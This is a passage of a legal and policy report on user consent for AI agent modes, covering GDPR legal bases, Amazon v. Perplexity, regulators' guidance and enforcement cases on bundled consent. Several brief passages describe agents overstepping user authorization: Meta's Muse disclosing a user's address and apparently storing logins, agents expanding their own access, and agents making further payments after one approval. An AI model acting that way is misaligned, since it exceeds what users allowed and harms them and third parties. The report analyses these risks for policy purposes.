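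That usually leaves legitimate interests, which may include the user's own interest in getting help with correspondence. The provider has a reasonable case for letting the agent read the friend's message to answer it, because the friend knew the user would read it and software has long sorted and searched people's mail. The case for keeping the message or training a model on it is much weaker. Few people who write to a friend expect an AI company's staff to see a screenshot of their message, as OpenAI's retired agent mode allowed in some circumstances.

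The friend has a right to object, but can't use it without knowing that the provider has the data. Article 14 requires companies to inform people whose data they obtain from someone else, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A provider with millions of connected mailboxes would very likely rely on that exception.

If the friend's message mentions an operation, even legitimate interests are not enough. The message contains health data, so Article 9 applies, and only the friend can give explicit consent. On a literal reading, the provider may have no lawful way to process the message, whatever the user has agreed to. Search engines also process sensitive data about people who never agreed to it. In GC and Others (C-136/17), the Court of Justice held in 2019 that Article 9's prohibition applies to a search engine only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities,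 which in practice means when someone asks it to remove a link. A court might make a similar allowance for agents, although the friend's message was sent to one person, unlike the published pages that search engines index.

The user is usually in a safer legal position than the provider. The GDPR does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity" (Article 2(2)(c)), which includes correspondence and keeping addresses (Recital 18). Someone who lets an agent answer a friend therefore does not need their own legal basis. The regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for such activities (Recital 18).

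The Court reads this exemption narrowly. In Lindqvist (C-101/01), a Swedish parish volunteer lost it by publishing details about colleagues on a website. In Ryneš (C-212/13), a Czech homeowner lost it because his security camera also filmed the street. A user whose agent posts publicly about other people, or handles mail for a business, could lose it too.

A provider might still argue that it only carries out the user's instructions, which would make it a processor under the GDPR. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and does not need its own legal ground, so if the user is exempt, nobody would have to justify the use of the friend's data. This argument is plausible when the provider sends a message that the user dictated. It fails once the provider decides for itself to keep the message, review it or train a model on it, because it then acts as a controller.

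### A website can refuse the agent

A user's authorization may not bind the websites the agent visits. The leading dispute, Amazon v. Perplexity, concerns the AI company Perplexity's Comet browser, whose agent can sign in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for hiding when Comet was shopping for a customer and for refusing to stop (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

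On 9 March 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal district judge in California, ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. On this view, customers could not authorize Comet to enter their own accounts if Amazon objected. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, soon put the order on hold.

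It then overturned the order on 4 August. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorization. The judges held that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers, with the agent's help. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that they relied on how Comet works. The browser takes screenshots on the customer's own machine and sends them to Perplexity, which returns instructions, so Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The court said the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose maker's servers contacted the website directly. The ruling therefore less clearly covers an agent that runs in a cloud browser.

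On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Comet, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). But the August ruling concerned only a temporary order under anti-hacking laws, and it left open contract claims, including breach of a website's terms.

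Amazon has now turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes the latest reported step in the case, an amended complaint that Amazon filed on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorized agent violated conditions they had accepted. Amazon also objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see people's passwords.

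The August ruling helps agent makers but may expose their users to liability. If the customer, not the agent maker, is accessing Amazon, then the customer may also be breaching Amazon's conditions by sending an agent. A user could give valid consent to every use of data on the agent mode's screen and still breach a contract with another company.

### How much is left for consent

One view is that consent is marginal to agent modes, because the provider can rely on its contract for the errand and on legitimate interests for security, while the user's consent can't cover the friend or the website. Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen go further in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, arguing that consent and purpose limitation, the rule that companies may use data only for stated purposes, become "functionally obsolete" when nobody can determine in advance what an autonomous agent will set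 out to do.

A company that uses that argument to replace consent with contract as its legal ground faces the same problem. The EDPB requires companies to assess what is necessary for a contract before they start using the data. A provider that cannot predict its agent's behavior well enough to describe it in a consent request will also struggle to show that the contract requires it. Unpredictability is a reason to restrict what the agent can do, whichever legal ground the provider chooses.

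Navaie, writing for the IAPP, argues that the GDPR remains workable if companies enforce it while the agent runs. The system would record the agent's current goal and detect when the agent proposed to widen it, for example from scheduling an appointment to labeling medical mail. It would then block the change, ask for fresh consent or refer it to a person. The system would rarely ask for consent, but it would ask when the user could see what was at stake.

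Consent may also be a good model where the law does not require it. A contract can offer the user a single package to take or leave, and under legitimate interests the provider weighs its own interests against the user's. Consent is the legal ground that requires the provider to let the user accept one use and refuse another, and change their mind later. A user deciding whether an agent may spend money or write to friends needs the same options, even though the GDPR may treat both actions as part of the contract. Otherwise, the provider would have to ask separately before using the mailbox to choose advertisements, but could cover the power to empty a bank account with a clause in its terms.

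## What have privacy regulators said about consent for AI agents?

In January 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on agentic AI. The law firm A&O Shearman describes the ICO as the first data protection regulator to tackle the subject, in *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*. Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, followed in February with a guide for organizations. On 27 October it added ten recommendations for users, *Cuidado con lo que le confías* ("Be careful what you entrust to it"). The most recent statement is the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, published on 4 December 2026.

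None of these texts changes the law, but some carry more weight than others. The ICO offers its "early thoughts", which A&O Shearman notes are not formal guidance. The AEPD calls its guide an introductory study, and it mostly lists measures organizations could adopt, along with advice for users. The Irish statement is short but carries more weight because it reports commitments the DPC obtained from companies it supervises on behalf of the whole EU. However, it is not a formal decision, and the DPC does not name the companies.

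| Statement | Written for | Weight | What a person gets to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO report, January 2026 | Organizations | Early view | Which information and systems the agent may use for a given purpose |
| AEPD guide, February 2026 | Organizations, leaving out domestic use | Guidance | Categories of data, processing and recipient |
| AEPD recommendations, October 2026 | Individual users | Advice | Access to each folder or calendar; each action with serious consequences |
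| DPC statement, December 2026 | Technology companies and the public | Result of supervision | Whether to opt out of model training |

On 12 November, the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, a forum of regulators, unanimously approved AI standards that include specific guidelines for agents, according to the AEPD's *La Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos aprueba unos Estándares internacionales pioneros* (2026). Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has issued a model governance framework for agentic AI, which the AEPD cites in its guide. The ICO also works on emerging technologies with the data protection authorities of the other G7 countries.

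### What people should be able to choose

The AEPD's February guide contains the most detailed proposal about consent. The AEPD suggests that organizations relying on consent could let people choose by category of data, processing and recipient, and in some cases keep an allow list and a block list. People should be able to change or withdraw their consent at any time, even when the agent's chain of steps draws on data from several organizations.

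In the train booking, a person might let the agent use the calendar for travel but not share its contents with anyone, and let it give the railcard number only to the rail company. With four kinds of data, three activities and three recipients, there would be 36 combinations, too many to review before buying a ticket. A short block list would be more practical, and could forbid the agent from opening messages from the clinic or sending anything to an advertiser.

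Under the GDPR, consent is given for specific purposes, but purpose is not one of the AEPD's three categories. "Processing" may cover it, because the AEPD uses that word for a whole activity in which an agent performs only some of the operations. A category of processing could then mean "booking travel" or "marketing". But if a company took it to mean operations such as reading and storing, people could have dozens of choices without any say over why the company reads their mail.

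The AEPD's proposal fits a travel company that uses an agent to handle its customers' bookings. There, the customer gives consent, while an employee operates the agent and controls its settings. The proposal does not directly cover someone at home using an agent to book a train, because the guide excludes domestic use.

The ICO is more concerned with how companies describe their purposes for using data. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, the main chapter of its report, it warns that organizations could define their purposes so broadly that they cover every operation an agent might perform. This would also weaken the duty to use no more data than necessary, because what is necessary depends on the purpose. The ICO therefore tells organizations to define a specific purpose for each stage of development and use, and not to give an agent access to information just because it might be useful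 later.

Many of the people the ICO consulted wanted granular controls, which let a user or organization decide in advance what an agent may access for a specific purpose. Some suggested giving the agent access to more information as it proves reliable. Others preferred wide access from the start, with controls, because an agent performs better when it knows more about its user. The ICO doesn't choose between these views, but its objection to speculative access favors starting with limited access.

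In November the ICO addressed advertising that uses language models and agents in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). The report lists "meaningful user choice and control" among the expectations that already apply to such advertising. A company that wants to select advertisements based on what an agent learns should therefore not assume that the new technology exempts it from those expectations.

### Sensitive data that turns up unexpectedly

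An agent may find or infer special category data, such as information about health or religion, while working on an unrelated task. The ICO expects organizations to assess beforehand whether this could happen. If it could, they need a valid exception to the ban on using such data and must tell people it may happen. A company that connects an agent to a mailbox would find it hard to argue that it did not foresee the agent reading a doctor's letter.

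Explicit consent is one possible exception, but the ICO thinks it may be hard to obtain unless people have a genuine choice. They would have one if the service worked adequately without the sensitive data, or if they could choose to share it for greater personalization. An agent searching a mailbox for a railcard number can offer that choice only if it can skip medical messages without reading the whole mailbox to identify them. As an alternative that does not depend on consent, the ICO suggests restricting the agent technically so that it cannot infer or use sensitive data.

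The ICO also expects agents' complicated data flows to make it harder to remove a person's information after they withdraw consent. By then, the agent might have saved a fact from an email to its memory, passed it to another service and used it in a later decision. Deleting the email would not undo any of this.

The AEPD recommends that organizations log the information an agent processes at each step, the sources it opens and the services it calls, partly so that people can manage their consent. Without these records, a company may not know what it has to delete. But detailed logs are another store of personal data, and could include the contents of a mailbox. In *Innovation opportunities*, a chapter on research it would like to see, the ICO asks how much personal information organizations need to store to govern agents.

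### Private messages and model training

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) secured commitments from several companies not to train AI models on private communications, rather than proposing better consent for that use. The companies had planned to train on data that agents and similar tools extracted from private message services, but made the commitments after what the DPC calls extensive engagement. The DPC considers such training a serious intrusion into the lives of users and non-users and says it does not comply with the GDPR.

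The DPC makes no exception for users who agree, which is consistent with the rule that the user in the train booking cannot consent for the friend. The DPC points out that people who write to an agent's user probably know nothing about the agent. A separate checkbox for model training would give the user a clearer choice, but it would still not give the friend a choice.

The DPC's position on special category data is less absolute. Companies may not train models on this data "unless in full compliance with the GDPR", so explicit consent or another exception could permit it. Several companies have also made commitments about this data, and talks with the DPC continue.

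For model training generally, the DPC reminds people of their right to opt out and encourages them to read companies' policies. Unlike consent, an opt-out lets the company use a person's data unless they object, so it does little for the friend, who may not know that the company has their data. The ban on training with private messages protects the friend even if they do nothing.

The statement covers only the use of personal data to train models. The DPC describes an agent's access to email and direct messages as unprecedented in scale, but does not decide when an agent may read those messages to carry out a task. A company could keep its promise about training and still let its agent search an entire mailbox for a railcard number. The DPC says it will continue to assess other data protection issues with agents, with its European counterparts.

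### Advice to users

The AEPD's October recommendations address private users, whom it had left out in February. The agency proposes five questions to ask before delegating a task: what the assistant can see, what it can remember, what it can do in the user's name, where it sends data, and whether the task affects anyone else.

The AEPD advises users to give an agent as little access as the service allows. They should share one folder or calendar instead of a whole account, and let the agent read content but require approval before it changes or deletes anything. The agent should also ask before opening information the user considers sensitive. If the service doesn't offer such limits, users should consider whether the task justifies connecting the agent at all.

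The AEPD recommends turning on confirmation for actions with consequences: sending, publishing, sharing, deleting, paying, entering a contract or accepting conditions. It warns against "permitir siempre" ("always allow") unless the user really needs a permanent authorization and understands its scope. It also advises users to check the recipient, amount, date and attachments in each confirmation request, because a summary can hide important details.

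Following this advice takes a lot of attention. The AEPD tells people not to press "approve all" just to stop the questions, and says that accepting every permission out of tiredness is not control. People who follow the advice will therefore see more questions than those who don't. An agent that asks only about consequential actions will ask fewer questions, but one that handles correspondence may still need approval for dozens of messages a day.

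The AEPD also wants users to tell the agent its limits, including whom it may write to, how much it may spend and when it must stop and ask. It regards an instruction such as "organize the dinner" as a blank check. But it cautions that limits typed into an instruction only guide the agent and do not replace permissions and confirmations. If Matt Robb had told Muse never to give out his address, he would have relied on the model to follow the instruction, and a setting that held every outgoing message for his approval would have avoided that kind of reliance.

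The AEPD also discourages tasks that combine content from strangers, access to private information and the power to act, much like the "Rule of 2" in its February guide. One of its examples is summarizing new mail and replying to everyone. It advises users who need such a combination to require confirmation before anything leaves their account.

Much of this is possible only if the agent's maker provides the settings. As Hennis (2026), in *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques*, reports, the AEPD also lists what providers should offer:

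- permissions that users can understand
- adjustable confirmation for high-impact actions
- an activity history
- an immediate way to stop the agent
- controls for managing and deleting memory
- a plain account of where the data goes and whether the provider uses it to train models
- an easy route for users to assert their rights over their data

The GDPR already requires companies to tell people who receives their data and to make their rights easy to exercise, but it does not mention a stop button or adjustable confirmations. A provider that leaves these out goes against the AEPD's advice but does not necessarily break the law.

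The ICO thinks members of the public are unlikely to have the knowledge or skills to apply and update rules for an agent without help, so suppliers need good governance before they sell one. It describes layers of protection in which the supplier builds in the basic safeguards, an organization adds its own, and individual users control what information they share, so that a user's careless click would do less damage. When the ICO announced its latest work on agents in October, Richard Nevinson said of companies' obligations that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Stan (2026) reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*.

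Agents might take over some privacy choices. In a survey for the ICO, two in five UK adults said they never read cookie policies or settings, and the regulator would like to see agents that compare such policies with a person's preferences. The AEPD is wary of agents that consent on a user's behalf and wants people to confirm before an agent accepts conditions. An agent could satisfy both regulators by refusing unwanted data uses on its own and asking the user before agreeing to anything.

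### How often the agent has to ask

Regulators treat how agents behave as a matter of safety and oversight. The ICO gives the example of a person who lets an agent make purchases up to a certain amount but requires it to ask before spending more. The AEPD's guide has a discussion of automation, separate from consent, that covers an agent's degree of autonomy and when a person should intervene. The AEPD also suggests requiring users, where necessary, to take an express action before an agent sends data to third parties or in bulk.

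In their passages on consent, none of the three regulators treats a behavior setting as something a person consents to. Suppose a user connects a mailbox to an agent that asks before sending each message, then switches to a mode that sends without asking. Under the AEPD's three categories, nothing has changed, because the agent uses the same mail for the same activity and writes to the same people. The company's record of consent would be the same before and after the switch, even though the user had given up the chance to stop a mistake.

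The AEPD comes closest to this problem when it discusses updates. It tells organizations to control when updates go live, because they may change an agent's functions or introduce new processing. It also tells users to review what they have connected whenever an assistant gains new features. These are sensible precautions, but neither requires the provider to ask the user again before the agent starts behaving differently.

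The ICO may say more in the statutory code it is preparing on AI and automated decisions. Its call for evidence on agents ran from 8 October to 20 November and will inform the code. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests for evidence under six themes. Eight concern transparency, including summaries and audit trails that show what an agent did and whose data it used. Such a summary helps a user discover a mistake, but only after it is too late to refuse the action. Only three requests concern fairness and purpose limitation. Four concern lawful processing, and the most specific of these is about how companies assess their legitimate interests when they train the models that coordinate agents.

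South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, plans to issue a guide to AI agents by the end of 2026. The guide will draw on a survey that Kim Byung-pil, a professor at the Korean university KAIST, presented to a commission policy council on 23 September. 최 (2026), in *AI가 '알아서' 일하는 에이전틱 AI 시대⋯"정보 승인·책임 기준 세워야"*, reports that Kim surveyed 15 organizations in Korea and abroad that develop or use AI. The organizations generally required a person to give final approval for payments, changes to personal data, transfers outside the organization and changes to permissions.

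The sample is small, and the uses Kim described were mainly in workplaces, such as software development and customer support. Still, the list is similar to the actions for which the AEPD recommends confirmation, with the addition of changes to permissions. An agent that could expand its own access could exceed the limits a user had chosen at the start. Some organizations also had a separate system that enforces permissions and policies, rather than the model, decide on access to personal data.

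The organizations were less certain about the law. Eight said it was unclear what legal role each participant has and who is responsible when something goes wrong. Seven were concerned about how far users can delegate their authority to an AI system. Six mentioned the purposes for which they may use information that an agent generates or combines, and six mentioned the rules for keeping and deleting conversation records and long-term memory.

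Kim urged the commission to go beyond warning about risks and specify in the guide which tasks an agent may carry out without human approval, with stricter rules for agents that have more autonomy or pose greater risks. If the commission agrees, it will set expectations for how often an agent has to ask for approval, a decision the Spanish and British regulators have so far left largely to organizations and users.

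## What have enforcement cases decided about bundled or stretched consent?

As of December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have decided whether a user validly consented to an agent mode. The Irish regulator obtained its commitments on private messages without a formal decision, and Amazon v. Perplexity is about whether a website can turn an agent away. The nearest precedents involve older products such as phones, app stores, televisions and cars, whose makers treated one act of agreement as covering more than the customer had understood.

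### One click for many purposes

In May 2018, within days of the GDPR taking effect, the campaign groups noyb and La Quadrature du Net complained about Google to the CNIL, France's data protection authority. The CNIL then followed the steps for creating a Google account on a new Android phone. Users had to tick one box to accept Google's terms of service and another to agree to the use of their information as described on the page and in the privacy policy. A "More options" link led to individual settings, where Google had already ticked the box for personalized advertising. Users who skipped the link saw a final window with a notice that the account would include personalized advertisements and instructions for changing this.

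The CNIL fined Google €50 million in January 2019. According to *The CNIL's restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros* (2019), which the EDPB republished, Google's two checkboxes made users consent to every purpose at once, from advertising to speech recognition, instead of to each one separately. Users also could not tell how much they were agreeing to, because the section on personalized advertising did not show how many Google services were involved. The CNIL published its decision along with the fine but did not tell Google how to redesign the screen.

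Google appealed to France's highest administrative court, the Council of State (2020), which upheld the fine on narrower grounds. Google had argued that one click could cover all purposes if a link led to separate choices, and it wanted the Court of Justice of the European Union to rule on this. The French court saw no need for that ruling because Google's first page said too little about advertising for anyone to give informed consent, and the separate choice behind the link relied on a pre-ticked box. These defects made the consent invalid whether or not the GDPR required separate consent for advertising.

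The judges said that accepting a service's general conditions as a whole is not specific consent. But a company could still argue that an "Accept all" button is valid if it comes with a clear explanation and a link to unticked choices. An agent's setup screen could easily look like this, with a large "Turn on agent mode" button above a small "Customize" link. The EDPB's guidelines would still weigh against this design, though they don't bind courts.

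The judges also criticized Google for describing advertising in the middle of a list of purposes that did not necessarily need consent. This criticism applies even more directly to agents. If one paragraph on an agent's setup screen covers both the calendar access an errand needs and advertising based on the user's mail, the user can't tell which is optional.

The comparison fails when the user wants to separate powers instead of purposes. The CNIL's reasoning would not require a company to offer separate choices for reading old tickets, paying the fare and writing to the friend, because all three serve the same trip.

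The European Commission's case against Meta concerned the lack of a less personalized but equivalent version of Facebook and Instagram. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest platforms to get consent before combining a person's data across their services, and to offer such an alternative to people who refuse. From November 2023, users in the EU could either agree to the combination for personalized advertising or pay a monthly subscription for a version without advertisements.

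In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for the period from March to November 2024. According to *Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025), Meta did not give users the specific choice that the Digital Markets Act requires or allow them to consent freely. Meta had 60 days to comply or risk periodic penalty payments. In *Why the Commission’s Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA* (2025), Meta replied that courts and data protection authorities in France, Denmark and Germany had supported paid alternatives to consent. It complained that it was now effectively the only company in Europe that could not offer users a choice between a subscription and a free, ad-funded service.

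By then Meta had already added a free option with "less personalized ads", introduced in November 2024, which the fine did not cover. Minutes of a May 2025 meeting, the European Commission's *Digital Markets Act Data related obligations sub-group to the High-Level Group* (2025), list what officials were still examining: whether Meta presented the options neutrally, whether users could dismiss the choice, whether new advertising breaks made the service worse, and how much less data Meta actually used. BEUC's *Analysis of Meta 2026 changes to its consent for ads mechanism* (2026) criticizes the same version for putting the new option late in the process and describing it in unclear, slanted language, which could lead users to think that the later steps did not matter.

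Meta then promised another version for January 2026 that would let users choose between sharing all their data for fully personalized advertising and sharing less. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) calls this the first such choice on Meta's social networks. heise online's *DMA* reported at the time that the case remained open because the Commission still wanted evidence of how the new version worked. In March 2026 noyb, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and another campaign group signed Check My Ads' *Open Letter DMA vs Meta* (2026), which urges the Commission to impose periodic payments on Meta. They argue that even advertising based on a small amount of personal data needs a legal basis.

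Users face a similar choice when an assistant comes only as a plain chatbot or as an agent with access to everything. The Meta decision suggests adding an intermediate option, such as an agent that can open one mail folder and one calendar. But the DMA applies only to services the Commission has designated, and most agent makers don't run one. An equivalent alternative is also harder to define for an agent. Facebook can show posts from friends without combining data for advertising, but an agent that can't see the calendar can't book a train around Thursday's meeting.

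The slow pace of the case is another problem. Between November 2023 and January 2026, Meta showed users at least three versions of the choice, and the only fine concerned the first. Agent makers change their products more often than that. At the May 2025 meeting, the EDPB asked whether the rule on combining data would also apply to Meta's use of personal data to train AI. The Commission said only that this could be an interesting topic for future meetings.

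### One approval that opened a window

The closest precedents for an agent that keeps acting after one approval involve children's mobile games. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought cases against Apple, Google and Amazon over in-app purchases. Children could buy virtual items while they played, and the store charged the parent's account. In Apple's store, most items cost between 99 cents and $99.99.

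Apple showed a general prompt asking for the account password. A parent who entered it approved one purchase and unknowingly opened a 15-minute window in which the child could make unlimited further purchases. One woman told Apple that her daughter had spent $2,600 in the game "Tap Pet Hotel", according to the FTC. Apple received at least tens of thousands of complaints about charges totaling millions of dollars.

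At first, Google did not ask for a password or any other approval, so a child could spend money by tapping on boxes in the game. In mid to late 2012, it introduced a pop-up that asked for the password. The FTC points out that the pop-up told people to type it in and click "CONFIRM" but never mentioned a charge. For 30 minutes after someone entered the password, further purchases did not require it.

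Amazon began offering in-app purchases in November 2011. From February 2013, it asked for a password if a purchase cost more than $20, if it came within five minutes of another one, or if the parent had turned on parental controls. Even then, entering the password often authorized purchases for the next hour, according to Kelley Drye's *Federal Court Finds Amazon Liable for Kids’ In-App Purchases*.

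| Company | What the parent did | Window for further charges | Refunds | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Entered a password at a general prompt | 15 minutes | At least $32.5 million | Settlement, 2014 |
| Google | Nothing at first; later entered a password at a prompt that did not mention a charge | 30 minutes | At least $19 million | Settlement, 2014 |
| Amazon | Often nothing; from February 2013, entered a password for some purchases | Often an hour | Up to $70 million | Court ruling in 2016; refunds agreed in 2017 |

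Apple and Google settled, so no court tested the FTC's allegations against them. Amazon refused to settle, and in April 2016 a federal judge in Washington State ruled that it had unfairly billed people without their express, informed consent. The judge denied the FTC a permanent injunction, seeing no real danger that Amazon would do it again (Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Judge rules that Amazon unfairly billed parents*). Amazon still had to pay refunds, which the law firm Davis+Gilbert puts at up to $70 million, more than Apple and Google together had agreed to pay.

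Writing for the FTC majority in *Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez and Commissioner Julie Brill*, Ramirez and Brill (2014) said Apple could keep the window as long as parents knew what they were authorizing. The unfair practice was Apple's failure to tell them. Under US law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Parents could not avoid a window they did not know about, and Apple could have told them by adding a few words to its existing prompt.

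Apple had disclosed the window in its terms and conditions. Ramirez and Brill thought this was not enough because companies cannot leave customers to search for important features of a payment system. They accepted that some parents would work out the rule from experience or an unexpected bill, but said Apple still had to tell people before the window opened. An agent's maker could expect the same answer if it argued that users soon learn how the agent behaves.

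Commissioner Joshua Wright dissented. He thought the harm affected a tiny share of Apple's customers, that some parents could have looked into the charges, and that Apple had enough commercial reason to explain its system without an order. He also wanted the FTC to study, before suing, how consumers would react to different disclosures. The majority replied that a company with a huge number of customers may not injure many of them just because they are a small percentage of the total. It also doubted that customers would leave Apple in response, since phone contracts typically ran for two years and learning a new system takes time.

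The case for the study Wright requested is stronger for agents than it was for Apple. Parents who read "Your password allows purchases for 15 minutes" can easily understand it and decide what to do, but we can't assume that users who read "The agent may take further steps to complete your task" can do the same.

The settlement also covered consent to future charges. Apple had to tell account holders the scope of that consent (including how long it lasts and which apps it covers), which account would be charged, and how to revoke consent, according to the law-firm article *In-App Purchases When They Are Not Just Child’s Play*. Apple had to show this information close to the activity that would lead to the charge, and people could withdraw consent at any time. Google accepted similar duties, including letting people opt out after consenting, Courthouse News reported.

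The terms of Apple's settlement would suit an agent's standing rules well. Suppose an agent asks "Pay €48 to the rail company?" and treats a "yes" as permission to keep paying until it has arranged the trip. It then buys a seat reservation, travel insurance and a taxi to the station. The user is in much the same position as the parents in the Apple case. To meet the settlement's standard, the prompt would have to mention the later payments, state when the permission ends, identify the card and explain how to stop. A button marked "Allow for this session" meets part of that standard if the user knows when a session ends.

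Unlike the parents, who had not asked anyone to buy virtual goods, the agent's user did ask for a trip, and a seat reservation may be part of what they wanted. The dispute would be about whether the agent interpreted the instruction reasonably, a question the FTC never had to consider when a child was tapping on a game.

Money is also simpler to describe and to return than most of what an agent handles. Apple could refund $2,600, but Meta could not take back Matt Robb's address once Muse had sent it to the buyer. An agent's permission also often has no time limit and ends only when the task is done. Even a fixed limit protects people less when an agent is acting, because an agent can take far more actions in 15 minutes than a child can.

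The FTC cases also set a lower standard than the GDPR does. A store had to tell parents about the window and get their agreement, but did not have to offer a version without it. An agent maker could meet this standard with a clear warning and a single button, but that button might not meet the GDPR's requirements that consent be specific and freely given.

Ramirez and Brill, writing for the majority, did not expect a company to anticipate everything that might go wrong with a complicated product. They faulted Apple because it had received many complaints, and had seen press reports since late 2010, but still had not explained the window. On that reasoning, an agent's first surprising action may be excusable. After months of reports that Muse acts in ways its users did not expect, Meta would find it harder to argue that it had no reason to change its prompts.

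### Settings whose names hid what they did

Three other FTC settlements concern people who did turn something on, or left it on, without learning what it did. In the first, from 2009, the retailer Sears had offered some customers $10 to join an online community and install software that would track their "online browsing". The FTC alleged that the software also recorded activity on secure pages, including bank statements and prescription records, and the subject lines and recipients of web email. Sears described this in full only in a long license agreement.

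The FTC argued that an accurate description in the license agreement could not correct the impression that "online browsing" had created. Sears paid no fine but had to destroy the data. It also had to describe any future tracking software on a separate screen, before the license agreement, and get the customer's express consent. The FTC used the same approach in orders against Google in 2011 and Facebook in 2012. Ramirez and Brill cite both for the rule that important facts about privacy must appear separately from the privacy policy or terms of use.

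An agent that works in a logged-in browser resembles the Sears program, because permission to "browse the web for you" also gives it access to the user's bank and clinic accounts. The resemblance is only partial, because users expect an agent to read pages, while Sears customers were only selling information about their habits.

The television maker Vizio had a setting called "Smart Interactivity", which it described as enabling program offers and suggestions. According to the FTC and the state of New Jersey, the setting was on by default and let Vizio collect a second-by-second record of what people watched on 11 million televisions, and Vizio sold that data to other companies. In 2017, Vizio agreed to pay $2.2 million, delete most of the older data, and obtain express consent after a prominent disclosure outside its privacy policy.

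Vizio's case is a warning about vague names such as "Important actions", and about access that a company switches on during setup. If Muse's notification access was on by default, as a Meta employee found, its users were in a similar position to Vizio's customers. One difference is that Vizio's "Smart Interactivity" provided very little in return for the data, while an agent that reads notifications can remind someone to answer their sister. A company could therefore call that access part of the service, and the question would be whether the user knew about it.

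General Motors promoted its Smart Driver feature as a way for people to assess their own driving. The FTC accused the company and its subsidiary OnStar of using a misleading enrollment process and of collecting drivers' precise locations as often as every three seconds. GM and OnStar sold location and driving data to other companies, including consumer reporting agencies, whose reports insurers used to set prices. The FTC announced a settlement in January 2025 and made the order final in January 2026.

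The order included no fine, but it bars General Motors from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For the order's twenty-year term, the company must get express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from connected cars, with exceptions such as emergencies. It must also let drivers obtain and delete their data and, where the car allows it, turn off precise location tracking.

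The five-year ban is unusual because it applies even to drivers who would consent. Neither the ban nor the commitments on private messages that the Irish regulator obtained depends on improving the consent screen.

Smart Driver also resembles an agent's memory. A user may turn memory on so that the agent remembers a railcard number, and the same record may later reveal how often they travel and where they stay. A provider that sold these details would be doing what the FTC accused General Motors of. But an agent that gives them to a hotel to book a room is doing its job. Because agents constantly have to disclose data to outsiders, a rule that requires consent for every disclosure would work better for cars than for agents.

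### Buttons that enrolled people or made refusal harder

The largest of these settlements by far was over Prime, Amazon's paid membership. The FTC alleged that Amazon enrolled millions of people without their clear agreement. During checkout, the option to buy without Prime was harder to find than the option to join, and some purchase buttons did not make clear that they also started a membership. To cancel, members had to go through a process that Amazon's staff called "Iliad", after the long Greek poem.

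In September 2025, a few days into the trial, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and refund $1.5 billion to customers. It must now provide a clear button for declining Prime, so it can't use labels such as "No, I don't want Free Shipping". It must also state the terms before people enroll and let them cancel easily, by the same method they used to sign up.

A software update might end with a "Continue" button that also turns on an agent mode, and the only way to refuse might be a link reading "No, I'll keep doing everything myself". This design would have both problems from the Prime case. But the FTC relied on a law about automatically renewing subscriptions, which protects people from charges they did not agree to. If the agent mode comes free with an account, that law does not apply, and a regulator would have to show that the button was unfair or deceptive in some other way.

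California's privacy regulator has acted against uneven choices even where no money was involved. In March 2025 it fined the carmaker Honda $632,500, partly over the privacy tool on its website. Visitors could allow all advertising cookies with one click but needed two to refuse them. Honda agreed to change the tool so refusing took no more steps than accepting. It also had to simplify its process for privacy requests, because it had been asking people for more information than it needed.

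Two months later the regulator fined the clothing retailer Todd Snyder $345,178. The company's cookie banner disappeared before visitors could use it, so for 40 days they could not opt out of the sale or sharing of their information. Todd Snyder had bought the tool from another company, but the regulator held the retailer responsible for checking that it worked.

The principle behind both cases would be easy to apply to an agent's controls, because an investigator can count clicks and test whether a button works. A person who can turn on an agent with one click should not need five to turn it off, and a "revoke access" control has to work in old sessions too. But Honda and Todd Snyder had obstructed the right under California law to opt out of the sale or sharing of personal information. California law gives people no equivalent right to refuse an agent's decision to spend money, contact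 a stranger or stop asking for approval.

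## How do current agent products ask for authorization?

Agent makers rely mainly on three controls. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) counted these controls across 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fourteen products let users write rules in advance, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 16 let users limit what the agent could reach, so many products combine them. Michael and Roesner set out to test whether such controls work as labeled, which the count doesn't measure.

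### Testing the labels

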